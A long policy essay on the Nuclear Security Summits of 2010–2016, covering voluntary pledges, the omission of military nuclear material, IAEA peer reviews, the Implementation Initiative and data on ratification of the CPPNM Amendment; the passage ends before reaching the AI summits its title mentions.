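# Voluntary Pledges and the Exclusion of Military Material: Two Limits of the Nuclear Security Summits, and Whether AI Summits Share Them

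## What the Nuclear Security Summits were and how they worked

The Nuclear Security Summits were four meetings at which national leaders discussed how to keep terrorists from getting material for nuclear weapons. They took place in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. US President Barack Obama started the series. About fifty states took part each time, along with the United Nations, the European Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear programmes. The summits produced no treaty. Governments announced steps they intended to take, mostly within their own countries, and reported their progress at the next summit.

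### The materials, and why terrorists would have to steal them

A nuclear explosive needs a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Specialists call both weapons-usable material. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, explains how states make them. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain the reaction; almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, typically with gas centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched, and the IAEA treats it as directly usable in a weapon, though weapon designers usually want more than 90 per cent because the bomb then needs less uranium.

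Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. It is called "separated" once a reprocessing plant has chemically extracted it from the spent fuel. Even plutonium from an ordinary power reactor would work in a simple, first-generation weapon.

Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for the summits, concluded in an essay for *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018), by Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, that the best way to stop nuclear terrorists is to guard the buildings where the material is kept. Enrichment and reprocessing take large, expensive and technically demanding plants, which no terrorist group is likely to build. Making a crude bomb from finished material is much easier. Terrorists wouldn't need the kind of weapon a state wants, which is small, reliable, safe for soldiers to handle and able to fit on a missile. They could settle for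 a large, unsafe device carried in a truck, and enough design information for that is already public.

At one time, Holgate writes, more than fifty countries had weapons-usable material on their territory, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union had equipped universities and research centres with reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist quoted in *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey 2016), counted 18 documented cases of theft or loss by 2010. In 2007, armed attackers struck a South African site that held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. When Obama opened the first summit, he told the other leaders that an apple-sized piece of plutonium could kill and injure hundreds of thousands of people.

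### Security, safeguards and disarmament

Nuclear security is the protection of nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage by people who are not acting for a state. It consists of guards, fences, cameras, background checks on staff, and records accurate enough to show when material is missing. The IAEA's guidance documents on nuclear security, the *Nuclear Security Series*, cover intentional malicious acts, while accidents belong to the separate field of nuclear safety.

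Safeguards are different from security, though the two are easy to confuse because the IAEA is involved in both. A safeguards inspector checks whether a government is diverting material to weapons by counting and measuring the material and comparing the result with the state's own accounts. The inspector does not test whether the guards could stop a robbery, so a laboratory with a broken fence can pass every safeguards inspection. About 500 kilograms of British civilian highly enriched uranium lie outside international safeguards, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an expert group that estimates world stocks. That does not show how well Britain guards the uranium.

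Disarmament, the reduction of nuclear arsenals, is a third matter, and diplomats have argued over it for half a century under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the bargain behind that treaty, states with nuclear weapons move towards giving them up, other states do not acquire them, and all may use nuclear energy peacefully. The summits deliberately avoided this dispute. Diehl and Humphrey, in *The April 2010 Nuclear Security Summit*, note that the first summit's documents do not mention by name the proposed treaty to end production of material for weapons, which Pakistan was blocking at the time. *Learning Lessons From the Nuclear Security Summit Process* (Sethi, 2020), a review of a history by India's former chief negotiator, attributes the summits' success partly to this narrow scope.

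### The rules that already existed

Most of what leaders endorsed at the first summit in 2010 had already been set out in writing. *Global Lockdown* (Turpen 2010) reviewed this earlier material a few months after the summit.

The oldest piece was the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980. Its parties must protect civilian nuclear material while it travels between countries and make its theft a crime. In 2005 they agreed on an Amendment that extends the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport. The Amendment could not take effect until two-thirds of the parties had ratified it, and by late 2010 only 26 had done so.

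Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every member of the United Nations. It requires states to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, and to maintain "appropriate effective" physical protection, a phrase the Council left undefined. The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, in force since July 2007, commits its parties to make such acts crimes and to prosecute or extradite suspects. It covers both military and civilian material, but deals with the conduct of individuals, not armed forces.

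The IAEA offered more detailed advice. Its main recommendations on guarding nuclear material and facilities, published as INFCIRC/225, are not binding, although some parties to the Convention have used them as a guide to meeting their obligations, according to a draft IAEA glossary (2020). The Agency also runs the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which sends a team of foreign experts to review a country's nuclear security, but only at the government's request. By March 2014, IPPAS had carried out 62 missions to 40 countries.

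Holgate writes that even after the summits, there were no binding international rules or inspections to verify that nuclear security was effective, because governments had always regarded it as their own sovereign affair. The Convention and Resolution 1540 do create legal duties, but her point is that they leave open how good the protection must be and who gets to check it.

### From Prague to the last summit

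In *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*, Obama (2009) announced an effort to "secure all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within 4 years". He promised "new standards" and said that the United States would host a summit on nuclear security within a year. American programmes had been doing practical work of this kind since 1991. According to Tobey, by the end of 2008 they had upgraded security at 148 Russian sites that stored nuclear weapons or material, and had helped to convert dozens of research reactors to fuel that is useless for bombs. But many projects were still waiting for a final signature. Gary Samore, who managed the summits in Obama's first term, told Tobey that their main value was as an "action forcing event", because leaders wanted to arrive with something to show.

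The White House chose which countries to invite. Holgate explains that a meeting of almost 200 leaders would have been unworkable, so the list was meant to represent the range of countries in the world, including those with large and small nuclear programmes and those with and without nuclear weapons. The White House invited India, Pakistan and Israel, which have nuclear weapons and are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but excluded Iran, North Korea and Syria on the grounds that they were in breach of their international obligations. Iranian officials replied that the outcome would not bind countries that had not attended.

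The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, by a Washington research and advocacy group, gives the bare record of the four meetings:

| Summit | Dates | States attending | Joint statements by groups of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 12–13 April 2010 | 47 | none |
| Seoul | 26–27 March 2012 | 53 | 13 |
| The Hague | 24–25 March 2014 | 53 | 14 |
| Washington | 31 March–1 April 2016 | 52 (Russia stayed away) | 21 |

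Most of the negotiation took place before the leaders met. Each government appointed a "sherpa", a senior official who negotiated the texts, and "sous-sherpas", who handled the details. Preparations for the Hague summit began in Istanbul in November 2012, sixteen months ahead. The summits left little time for debate. Tobey calculates that giving each head of delegation ten minutes would have taken more than eight hours. The organisers tried other formats, and in The Hague the leaders worked through a simulated emergency involving a radioactive device.

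### Communiqués, house gifts and gift baskets

Every summit ended with a communiqué that all participants had approved. Because any government could object, the wording is cautious. In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Seoul Communiqué* (2012), the leaders "encourage" states to reduce their use of highly enriched uranium "where technically and economically feasible". They also encourage states "in a position to do so" to announce voluntary steps by the end of 2013. The Arms Control Association's *States Make New Nuclear Security Pledges* (2012) reports that the host, South Korean President Lee Myung-bak, conceded that this created no legal obligation but thought the deadline important. The 2010 summit also issued a longer list of measures, the White House's *Work Plan of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit*, which participants accepted as a "political commitment" to carry out the applicable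 parts "on a voluntary basis".

The summit communiqués changed little between 2010 and 2016 on who is responsible for securing nuclear material. In the White House's *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (2010), the leaders reaffirmed the "fundamental responsibility of States" to keep all nuclear materials secure, and added that this "includes nuclear materials used in nuclear weapons". The Seoul communiqué, the communiqué of the Nuclear Security Summit (2014) in The Hague, and the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016) repeat the idea. Each state is therefore responsible for its own material but not accountable to the others for it. In 2016, American officials wanted to go further and state that heads of government have a responsibility they cannot delegate. Tobey writes that negotiation reduced this to the sentence "We, as leaders, are conscious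 of our responsibility."

Countries made their more concrete promises outside the communiqués. Diplomats called a pledge by a single country a "house gift", after the present a guest brings to dinner. Thirty countries brought 67 of them to the first summit. Ukraine, for instance, promised to give up its highly enriched uranium, and Norway offered $3.3 million over four years to the IAEA's nuclear security fund. In Seoul, 49 of the 53 participants made national pledges, and by the end all 53 had made some.

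The Seoul summit introduced joint statements, known as "gift baskets". Unlike a consensus text, which can go no further than its most reluctant signatory allows, a gift basket needed the agreement only of the states that chose to sign it. In 2012, 31 countries signed one on protecting sensitive nuclear information. The most ambitious, which became known as the Implementation Initiative, came from the summit in The Hague. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, its 35 signatories undertook to build the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations into their national regulations and to accept periodic peer reviews.

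Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than 935 pledges over the four summits, an average of 18 per state, while Tobey counts nearly 300 national commitments and nearly 50 joint ones. The larger total may include each joint statement once for every country that signed it. Governments reported on their own progress at the following summit, and expecting to report gave them some reason to act, but the summits set up no system of their own to track whether they did act. Reif and Horner (2016) report in *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns* that the leaders ended the series in 2016 and passed parts of its agenda to five existing institutions and initiatives, including the IAEA and the United Nations.

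### Two criticisms

Tobey, a former senior official of the US National Nuclear Security Administration who mostly admired the summits, named two gaps they left, and other specialists have also raised both. One is that all the commitments were voluntary. A government that broke a pledge faced embarrassment at most. The summits set no binding standard for how well a state must protect its material, and no state had to let outside experts review its security.

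The other limit concerns military material. The communiqués explicitly cover it, but the Arms Control Association records that the summits' focus "remained on nuclear material in the civil sphere" and that they did not address the security of military stocks. According to the IPFM's figures, more than two-thirds of the world's weapons-usable material was in weapons or available for them at the start of 2025. A president could sign a communiqué covering all nuclear material, including material in weapons, and then bring a house gift that dealt only with a university reactor.

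## The case that voluntary pledges were not enough

Early in 2014, before the summit in The Hague, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published an index ranking countries by how well they protected weapons-usable material. NTI is an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Rohlfing (2014), its president at the time, argued in *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing at the Launch of the 2014 NTI Nuclear Materials Security Index* that after two summits the world still had no shared system for securing the material.

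She named four gaps. There were no common international standards. No governing body had the mandate and the resources to oversee states. Nobody expected a government to take steps that would let other governments judge whether its security worked. And no mechanism existed to hold a government accountable if it neglected its security.

Rohlfing gave the example of armed guards, which most states with weapons-usable material require their facilities to keep on site. In some places, though, a facility under attack would have to call the local police or a military unit and wait. This matters because a security system has to detect intruders, slow them down and get a response force to them before they leave with the material. If the police are half an hour away, the fences and locks have to hold for half an hour. A government might have reasons for relying on outside forces, and the arrangement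 might work well where the police are nearby. She objected that each government decided the matter alone, and that other countries had no agreed standard to cite if they thought it had decided badly.

She traced the gaps to a belief, common among governments, that nuclear security is only a sovereign responsibility and not a shared one. But weak security in one country also endangers others, since thieves can steal material in one country and use it in another. The belief has lasted. The IAEA's 2025 review of nuclear security still states that responsibility within a state "rests entirely with that State".

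Rohlfing's criticism extended beyond the countries near the bottom of the index to the United States and Britain. The United States had promised in 2010 to ratify two treaties against nuclear terrorism, including the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, but four years later Congress had still not passed the necessary legislation. In Britain, guards at a nuclear weapons site had missed patrols because they were asleep for part of their shift. Rohlfing knew about this from a news story, and no international arrangement required Britain to disclose it.

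### The wording of the communiqués

Complaints about the summits' wording began the day after the first one ended. *Controlling Nuclear Materials Worldwide* (Ford, 2010), a talk given at a conference in Washington, compared the summit unfavourably with Security Council Resolution 1540, which had already made some nuclear security measures a legal duty, whereas states could follow or ignore the summit's work plan. Ford also thought there were already enough plans. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which Presidents Bush and Putin launched in 2006, had its own statement of principles and 77 participating countries by early 2010. He thought governments lacked the willingness to do the work once their leaders had gone home.

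Ford's criticism also weakens the case for a treaty, because he said that legal requirements, too, are only as good as the willingness of the parties to act on them.

Twomey (2012), in *After the Summit*, counted 28 instances in which the communiqué from the second summit, in Seoul, "encouraged" states to act, and none in which it "required" them to. The count proves less than it seems to, since a consensus text with no legal force cannot require anything.

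Twomey's other evidence is stronger because it concerns what governments did when they were free to go further than the communiqué. The leaders had mentioned INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's main recommendations on physical protection, but only a handful of countries made new commitments to adopt them. Only nineteen supported a kit for helping states write nuclear security laws. Twomey, who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, also disliked the number of separate agreements, because states could pick the ones that suited them and progress was hard to measure without a common baseline.

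Voluntary reporting can leave gaps, as it has with one pledge that came out of the summit process. Twenty-one countries have joined a joint statement on reducing the civilian use of highly enriched uranium, which comes with a standard form for declaring how much they hold. The annual Hiroshima Report, from Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), covers six members of the group that have such uranium. Only two of them, Australia and Norway, have ever submitted the form, and no country has used it since 2020. France, Germany and Britain instead publish their figures alongside an annual declaration of civilian plutonium. A reader who wants to compare countries therefore has to assemble the numbers from different places, and for some countries will not find them.

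The third summit partly closed one of Rohlfing's gaps. In *NSS 2014*, its assessment of the meeting, NTI welcomed the leaders' agreement on measures that would give other countries confidence in their security without revealing sensitive information, and called this a significant change for the field. It still wanted the 2016 summit to turn the principle into a working system that held every participant accountable for its commitments.

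Two specialists quoted by Reif and Horner criticised what the 2016 summit produced. Matthew Bunn of Harvard found "no firm new nuclear security commitments" in the communiqué. The leaders also adopted action plans for five institutions that were to carry on the work, but Bunn thought these contained few steps that the institutions were not already taking. Trevor Findlay, an associate of the same research centre at Harvard as Bunn, judged the plan for the IAEA, the most important of the five, "more wish list than action plan". It gave the Agency no new powers or money. Findlay argued that the leaders could at least have proposed making the Agency's voluntary recommendations binding one day, but had not. A White House official had said two months earlier that binding standards did not have enough support within the IAEA.

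### How an IPPAS mission works

Outside review existed before the summits. The IAEA has run its advisory service, IPPAS, since 1995, and many of the pledges on peer review mention it by name. Critics question how much the rest of the world can learn from such a review. Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant (2016) describe the procedure in detail in *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews*. They favour the service and want the IAEA to expand it, which makes their account of its weaknesses more convincing.

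To start a mission, a government makes a formal request and chooses which of five modules the team will review. The modules cover the national system of laws and regulators, the protection of a particular facility, transport, radioactive sources such as those in hospitals, and computer security. The IAEA is developing a sixth, on the accounting and control of nuclear material, according to its *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025).

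The next step is a preparatory visit, which lasts two to five days according to an IAEA summary of the service. The Agency then selects a team, normally five to nine experts from other countries, which spends about two weeks in the host country. For the national module, the experts study the legislation, the licensing of facilities, and how regulators work with police, customs and intelligence services. They also look at the "design basis threat", a government's description of the attackers that its facilities must be able to withstand. At a facility, they examine the security plan, the alarms and barriers, the checks on staff, the response force and its communications, and the exercises that test all of these.

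A review can examine just a small sample of facilities in detail. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a team of nine spent eleven days reviewing the United States. The team assessed the national system for nuclear material and facilities, and fully reviewed physical protection at one facility, a site for reactor experiments at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico.

Before leaving, the experts discuss a draft report with their hosts at an exit meeting, and the government later sends comments. The final report arrives about two months after the mission, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*. The report lists recommendations, suggestions and examples of good practice. The process can take a year and a half from first planning to final report. A follow-up mission may then check what the government has done about the recommendations, but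 again only if the government asks for one.

Almost nobody outside the host government sees a mission's report. The IAEA treats the whole report as "highly sensitive", its highest level of confidentiality, and the host alone decides whether to release any of it. The Agency's press release normally gives the mission's dates and the team leader's name but none of the findings. Since 2016 the Agency has also kept a database of more than 500 good practices from the missions, but only government-designated officials can consult it, and an entry needs the host's permission. The entries describe what the experts admired but not what they thought was wrong.

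Some of this secrecy is justified because a list of a facility's weak points would help an attacker. But Nilsson and colleagues point out that this reason applies mainly to individual facilities. The review of a country's laws and regulators contains very little that needs protecting, and by 2016 the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada had published that part of their results. Nilsson and colleagues concede that elsewhere the system does not give outsiders substantive information about whether a country's nuclear security is effective.

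IPPAS is also a weaker check than the phrase "peer review" may suggest. The IAEA says in its guidelines that a mission is "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". The experts compare what they find with the treaties, IAEA guidance and good international practice, and give advice, but they cannot fail a country.

Some governments do act on the advice. The Hiroshima Report records that Canada has changed its nuclear security regulations in response to proposals from its IPPAS mission, for example by requiring security training for new employees. The mission was in 2015, and the official gazette published the amendments in October 2025. Japan has completed a full cycle of review. World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission assesses Japan's nuclear security* lists a mission in 2015, a follow-up in 2018 and a second full mission in 2024. Even in this conscientious case,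 nine years passed between the two full reviews, while Nilsson and colleagues recommend an interval of four to six years.

IPPAS has grown slowly. By October 2016 it had carried out 74 missions in 46 states, an average of 3.6 a year since 1996. A later IAEA count, for the service's 25th anniversary, was 96 reviews in 57 countries, including 22 follow-ups. The 100th mission took place in Zambia in 2023, and by May 2025 more than 60 countries had hosted at least one. The service's current pace is less clear. *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (Holgate, 2025) counts only three missions in 2024, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic, but the IAEA's own page shows IPPAS teams at work that year in at least four countries: Japan, Romania, Rwanda and Zimbabwe.

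Either figure is far below what regular reviews for everyone would require. Nilsson and colleagues estimate the need at about 20 missions a year. Half would go to the 56 countries with a power or research reactor, enough to visit each roughly every five years, and the other half to countries that have only strong radioactive sources. The IAEA did not have enough qualified experts for such a programme in 2016, so most governments would have had to wait even if all had volunteered. It also had no system for certifying the experts it used.

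Russia, which has the largest stock of weapons-usable material in the world, had not hosted a mission by October 2016. Of the other four states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France had all hosted missions, and China had asked for one.

### The Implementation Initiative

The most serious attempt to close the gaps without a treaty was the Implementation Initiative. The United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, the three countries that had hosted summits, announced it in The Hague on 25 March 2014. Jonathan Herbach, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, analysed its text a few months later. The signatories, as Herbach (2014), in *The Nuclear Security Implementation Initiative*, sets out, committed themselves to four things:

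- to "subscribe to" the IAEA's fundamental principles of nuclear security;
- to "meet the intent of" its more detailed recommendations, including INFCIRC/225, through national regulations and other measures;
- to keep improving their security by assessing themselves, hosting peer reviews "periodically" and acting on the recommendations;
- to ensure that the people responsible for nuclear security are "demonstrably competent".

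They also said they intended to do at least one thing from a further list, such as lending experts for IPPAS missions or giving money to the IAEA's nuclear security fund.

On paper, this answers much of Rohlfing's complaint. The IAEA's guidance would serve as the common standard, and the peer reviews would reassure other countries. Ken Luongo, the president of a Washington group called the Partnership for Global Security, thought that full implementation would be the beginning of international standards. In *2014 Nuke Security Summit Paves Way for Future Regime* (Schneider and Fletcher, 2014), he also compares the list of signatories to a photographic negative, because the countries missing from it would have to explain themselves or let others assume that they were less serious.

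The 35 original signatories included four countries with nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which also have them, did not sign, and neither did Saudi Arabia or Jordan. In October 2014 the Dutch government had the IAEA circulate the text to all its members as INFCIRC/869, so that countries outside the summits could join. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, Jordan became the 36th participant in November 2015. China and India joined in 2016, around the time of the last summit. Growth then stopped, and Holgate wrote in 2025 that only one of the joint summit pledges the IAEA had circulated this way, on insider threats, had attracted any new country in the previous five years.

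None of the signatories took on a legal duty. In the introduction to the Initiative, the governments stated that the IAEA's guidance would stay non-binding. A state that subscribes to a principle has not promised any particular measure, because a principle is too general to be obeyed or broken the way a rule is. Herbach thought that "subscribe" had to mean more than agreeing that the principles are important, and that a signatory ought to build them into its national system. He found it hard to say what meeting the "intent" of the recommendations involved. The recommendations' general purpose is to help states set up an appropriate and effective system of nuclear security, so a government that already considers its system appropriate and effective could say it has kept its promise without changing anything.

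In the country in Rohlfing's example, the staff of a facility under attack must call the police and wait. If its government signed the Initiative, it could decide that a police response met the intent of the guidance. It might be right, but the Initiative has no monitoring body, so no one would have the job of checking. NTI later produced the *INFCIRC 869 Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence*, which suggests how a government could carry out each promise. The suggestions were useful because the Initiative's text left so much open, but they came from a private organisation, and governments were free to ignore them.

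The promise to host peer reviews is easier to test, since a mission either takes place or does not. But the reviews need only happen "periodically", which sets no interval, so a government that had one in 2015 and planned another for 2035 would still be within the wording. Herbach argued that "periodically", together with the promise to act on recommendations, ought to mean regular follow-up missions. He hoped that governments would read it that way and that a habit of monitoring would develop.

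Herbach nevertheless considered the Initiative a highly important development, given that states were not willing to accept new legal obligations. He worried that governments would treat it as a substitute for law. He argued that only a binding agreement creates obligations for which other states can hold a government accountable. When he wrote, eight of the signatories had not joined the Amendment to the Convention, and seven had not joined the convention against nuclear terrorism. Some governments had therefore promised to follow guidance that went further than treaties they had not yet accepted.

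According to his article, very few parties to the original Convention had told the IAEA about the laws and regulations that put it into effect, although the Convention already requires them to do so. Holgate similarly points out that none of the treaties in this field has any means of enforcement. A binding standard would give other governments grounds for complaint, which the Initiative does not, but it would not make much difference unless someone also checked whether states were meeting it.

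### A draft treaty

The Nuclear Security Governance Experts Group drafted such an agreement, a model International Convention on Nuclear Security, and released it in Washington in 2015, a year before the last summit. Two former ambassadors to the IAEA, Kenneth Brill of the United States and John Bernhard of Denmark, argued for it in a Gulf News article (2015). Bernhard also co-wrote the study of IPPAS with two others.

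Brill and Bernhard described three gaps, which overlap with Rohlfing's four, and the convention they wanted had a part for each.

The first gap was the lack of binding standards. Under a convention, the parties could have taken the IAEA's existing guidance as a basis and made it obligatory, rather than inventing new rules. This would also have removed the uncertainty about what it means to meet the "intent" of a recommendation. The two ambassadors wrote that the IAEA's member states asked it to offer guidance, not to impose obligations, although many people assume it already sets binding standards.

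A process for assessing how states applied the standards would have closed the second gap by providing the overseer and the reassurance that Rohlfing found missing. It would also have changed outside review. An IPPAS team advises a government that has invited it, while an assessment under a convention would have checked whether the government was meeting its legal obligations.

Brill and Bernhard considered a regular conference of the parties the most important part of their proposal. It would have addressed the third gap they identified, the lack of any mechanism for reviewing and improving the whole arrangement over time. Threats change, and a rule that made sense before cheap drones may no longer make sense. The summits had provided regular meetings for a while, but they were about to end. A conference of the parties would have continued whether or not a particular president took an interest.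 It would also have been an obvious place to ask a government why it had fallen short, and most treaties provide little more accountability than that.

They expected the objection that a worldwide negotiation would never succeed, and answered that a fairly small number of relevant countries could negotiate the convention and bring it into force. Others could then join until membership was universal. The convention would supplement the existing treaties and voluntary arrangements without replacing them. They asked the leaders to set up a negotiating group at the 2016 summit.

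The leaders did not do so, and no such convention exists. The Amendment, which finally took effect in May 2016, is still the only binding international agreement that requires physical protection of nuclear material and facilities (Neakrase 2026, *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*). Its parties met to review it in 2022 and are due to meet again in 2027, which provides a version of the conference that Brill and Bernhard wanted. But these meetings are not automatic, and a majority of the parties had to ask for the second one. Neakrase, who works on nuclear policy at NTI, describes a permanent schedule as the most ambitious option for 2027.

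Starting with a small group of willing states would have made a treaty easier to negotiate, but the first countries to accept binding standards would probably have been those that already took nuclear security seriously. The Implementation Initiative had the same drawback. Russia had declined to sign even a voluntary promise to follow the IAEA's guidance, and it could also have declined to join a treaty.

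## The case for voluntary pledges

Officials could defend the summits' voluntary pledges by showing that governments would not accept binding law, even if law would have been better. A senior White House official made that argument in an email to *Arms Control Today* on 12 February 2016, seven weeks before the last summit. According to Reif and Horner, the official pointed out that after more than ten years the 2005 Amendment to the Convention still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect, and that only a fraction of the IAEA's members had joined the Implementation Initiative. The official concluded that too few members were ready to support binding standards.

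Even this non-binding promise to follow the Agency's guidance had only 36 participants in an organisation of more than 160 states. Governments that would not sign it were unlikely to accept the same guidance as an obligation. This is an argument against a treaty that needs every Agency member's support, but it does not rule out an agreement among the 36, which is closer to Brill and Bernhard's proposal to start with a small group.

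Slow ratification does not always mean opposition, either. The Obama administration supported the Amendment throughout, but the wait for Congress delayed American ratification until 31 July 2015. This does little to help the case for a treaty, since a new convention would have had to get through the same legislatures.

*The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) traces the use of pledges partly to American politics. Many people in Washington remained sceptical of treaties, so the administration looked for other ways to make progress on problems that need collective action that nobody can compel. Climate negotiators adopted a similar method in Paris in 2015, when governments submitted their own national contributions. The Paris conference also agreed on a detailed system of monitoring and reporting, which the summits never had, so voluntary pledges can be combined with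 outside scrutiny.

Some specialists who wanted much stricter rules agreed with the official about the timing. Malin and Roth (2016) called binding international standards "unfortunately out of reach for the present" in *A New Era for Nuclear Security*. They suggested that a group of like-minded states draw up demanding principles, apply them to all their own stocks and invite others to join. The principles would include well-equipped guards on site, exercises with mock attacks on facilities, and independent regulators with the power to enforce the rules.

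John Barrett, the president of the Canadian Nuclear Association, said at an industry meeting alongside the 2016 summit that mandatory standards might be "too much too soon". He thought they would take time because they often do not fit countries' existing legal systems. Meanwhile, he suggested, some companies could form "coalitions of the willing" and jointly accept higher standards, or the industry could agree on benchmarks. A company that stayed out would still have to explain how it was working toward the same goal.

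A working group under Barrett wrote a list of questions for companies to ask themselves, such as whether the board has a way to review security policy and performance, and if not, why not. Nobody outside the company could have required an answer.

Roger Howsley, who ran the World Institute for Nuclear Security, an organisation that spreads good practice, was more concerned with motives. He wanted company boards not just to comply with regulations but to believe that security was essential to their business. A company may buy the cameras a rule requires and then stop thinking about security, but it could treat a voluntary benchmark the same way.

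### Going ahead without the reluctant

Group pledges also kept reluctant governments from vetoing what others wanted to do. Argentina, India and Russia objected in principle to joint statements by groups of states because they thought the summits should work by consensus. Choubey reports this in *From Sprint to Marathon*, based on information from officials involved in preparing the summit in The Hague. If the three had prevailed, the Implementation Initiative would have needed the approval of every participant, including Russia, which never signed it.

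India then joined the Initiative in 2016, along with China. Malin and Roth write that neither country had previously been open to joining such initiatives. Defenders of pledges hoped that willing states would go first and that some of the others would follow once they saw that the commitment was tolerable or that staying out was embarrassing.

Reporting developed in a similar way. At a preparatory meeting in Buenos Aires in November 2010, officials proposed a standard table for governments to report what they had done. Some participants strongly resisted and the others dropped the idea, according to Cann (2012), in *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation*. Yet more than 90 per cent of participants published progress reports in both 2012 and 2014, in formats of their own choosing. Before the summits, most regular reporting on nuclear security consisted of submissions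 to a United Nations committee or a paragraph in a speech at the IAEA's annual conference.

The free format probably made governments more willing to report, but Cann points out that it also let them describe what they did well and leave out the areas where they were behind.

### How many pledges governments kept

Cann found that governments had carried out about 80 per cent of the national commitments from the first summit by February 2012. Cann and colleagues later put the share at more than 90 per cent by the Seoul summit that March. According to the White House's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2016), participants made over 260 national commitments across the first three summits and had implemented more than three-quarters of them.

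Some of the pledges were easy to keep. Britain received credit for ratifying the convention against nuclear terrorism, which it had done in September 2009, seven months before the first summit. Chile received credit for giving up its 18 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which had left the country in March 2010. The White House's *Highlights of the National Commitments made at the Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) describes Argentina and Australia as "moving toward" ratification of a treaty, a promise that is hard to break. Cann found signs of progress on every commitment except Kazakhstan's, which was only to consider setting up a training centre.

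An action taken before the summit may still have been partly due to it. Obama had announced the meeting a year ahead, so governments had time to prepare something to bring.

### Did the summits speed up ratification?

Defenders also credit the summits with speeding up ratification of the Amendment. Malin and Roth write that the summit process helped build support for it. The White House's *Status of the 2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection* (2016) counts 78 ratifications since April 2009, the month of Obama's speech in Prague.

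Ratification dates make this testable. The table gives yearly totals from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, up to the day the Amendment had enough ratifications to take effect.

| Year | States ratifying | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1 | 1 |
| 2006 | 5 | 6 |
| 2007 | 7 | 13 |
| 2008 | 9 | 22 |
| 2009 | 11 | 33 |
| 2010 | 12 | 45 |
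| 2011 | 7 | 52 |
| 2012 | 9 | 61 |
| 2013 | 10 | 71 |
| 2014 | 12 | 83 |
| 2015 | 7 | 90 |
| 2016 (to 8 April) | 12 | 102 |

Thirty-five states had ratified before the first summit opened on 12 April 2010, and 67 more ratified over the next six years. Turpen's figure of 26 for 2010 was probably out of date, since the ratification dates give that total only in the middle of 2009.

The yearly totals give the claim little support. The pace rose every year before the first summit. From 2011 to 2015 it averaged nine a year, slightly below the average of ten in 2008 and 2009. In Seoul the leaders set 2014 as the target year for the Amendment to take effect, but Loukianova notes in *Improving Nuclear Security* that they missed it.

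Comparing the states that attended summits with those that did not is no more conclusive. Of the 53 participants, 19 had ratified before the first summit and 47 had by 8 April 2016. Among all other states, the number rose from 16 to 55. A much larger share of participants had ratified by 2016, but their share was also larger before the first summit.

The summits' influence is easier to see in the exact dates. Britain ratified four days before the first summit. Israel ratified ten days before the Seoul summit, and Sweden three days before it. In 2016, New Zealand and Pakistan ratified in the two weeks before the last summit, and Azerbaijan ratified on its opening day. Six participants therefore ratified in the two-week periods leading up to the four summits, which total eight weeks. In all, 29 participants ratified between April 2010 and April 2016. At an even pace, fewer than one would have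 ratified in those eight weeks.

Pakistan is a good example. At the 2014 summit, its prime minister announced that the government was reviewing what the Amendment would require it to do. Pakistan ratified the Amendment a week before the next summit.

The 2016 rush to ratify extended well beyond the summit participants. In late February the Amendment was still eleven ratifications short, according to *IAEA Chief Presses for CPPNM Amendment Entry Into Force* (Schneidmiller, 2016). All eleven arrived between 11 March and 8 April, and *CPPNM Amendment to Enter Into Force Next Month* (Tabirian, 2016) reports that Nicaragua's brought the total to the required 102. Eight of the eleven countries, among them Paraguay, Serbia and the Marshall Islands, had never attended a summit and so had no summit pledges to keep. A diplomatic campaign is a more likely explanation. The head of the IAEA was pressing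 governments to ratify, the United States was offering help, and the summit provided a deadline.

This evidence suggests that the summits affected when states ratified, but it does not show that they persuaded states that would otherwise never have ratified. Timing mattered because the Amendment bound nobody until the 102nd ratification. At nine ratifications a year, the final eleven would have taken more than a year.

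### Promises to do what was already planned

The main theoretical objection to relying on the record of kept promises is older than the summits. In the 1990s, several scholars found that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them, and concluded that enforcement matters little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to make and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

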